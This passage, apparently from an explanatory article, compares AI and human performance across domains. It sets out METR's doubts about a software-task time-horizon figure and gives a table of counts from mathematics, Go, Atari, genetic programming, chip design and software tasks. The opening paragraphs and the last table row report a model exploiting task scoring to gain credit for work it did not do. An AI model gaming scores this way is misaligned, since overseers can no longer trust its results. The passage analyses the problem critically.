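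METR considers neither figure robust. Counting exploits as successes credits the model with work it didn't do. Counting them as failures may be too harsh, because the model might have solved some of those tasks legitimately if the exploit hadn't been available. METR also considers its current tasks unreliable above 16 hours, and the higher figure is far above that.

Any comparison between a machine and people that relies on a score overstates the machine's advantage if the machine exploits the scoring and the people don't. The size of the error depends on how many of the machine's high scores come from exploits, which is the second question.

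### The counts side by side

The figures below answer different questions, so averaging them would be meaningless.

| Domain | Comparison | Count | Yardstick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, first AlphaEvolve study | Best-known solutions to more than 50 open problems | About 20% improved, 75% matched | Score from a verifier |
| Mathematics, Georgiev and colleagues | Best-known results on 65 problems | Roughly 23 improved, 30 matched, 8 missed, 4 unclear | Score from a verifier, with further checks on some results |
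| Mathematics, Wang and colleagues | 103 problems without a known solution | 6 solved by the best model | Automatic checks, then experts |
| Go | AlphaGo against Lee Sedol | 4 of 5 games won | Rules of the game |
| Atari | Agent57 against a human benchmark | 57 of 57 games won | Game score |
| Genetic programming | Patents, published results and contests | At least 76 successes, number of attempts unknown | Any one of eight prize criteria |
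| Chip floorplanning | Human layouts and other software | Google reports better or comparable layouts on 5 blocks; critics dispute this | Wire length, speed, power and area |
| Software tasks | GPT-5.6 Sol against the time skilled people need | 11.3 hours, or over 270 | Test score, with exploits counted as failures or as successes |
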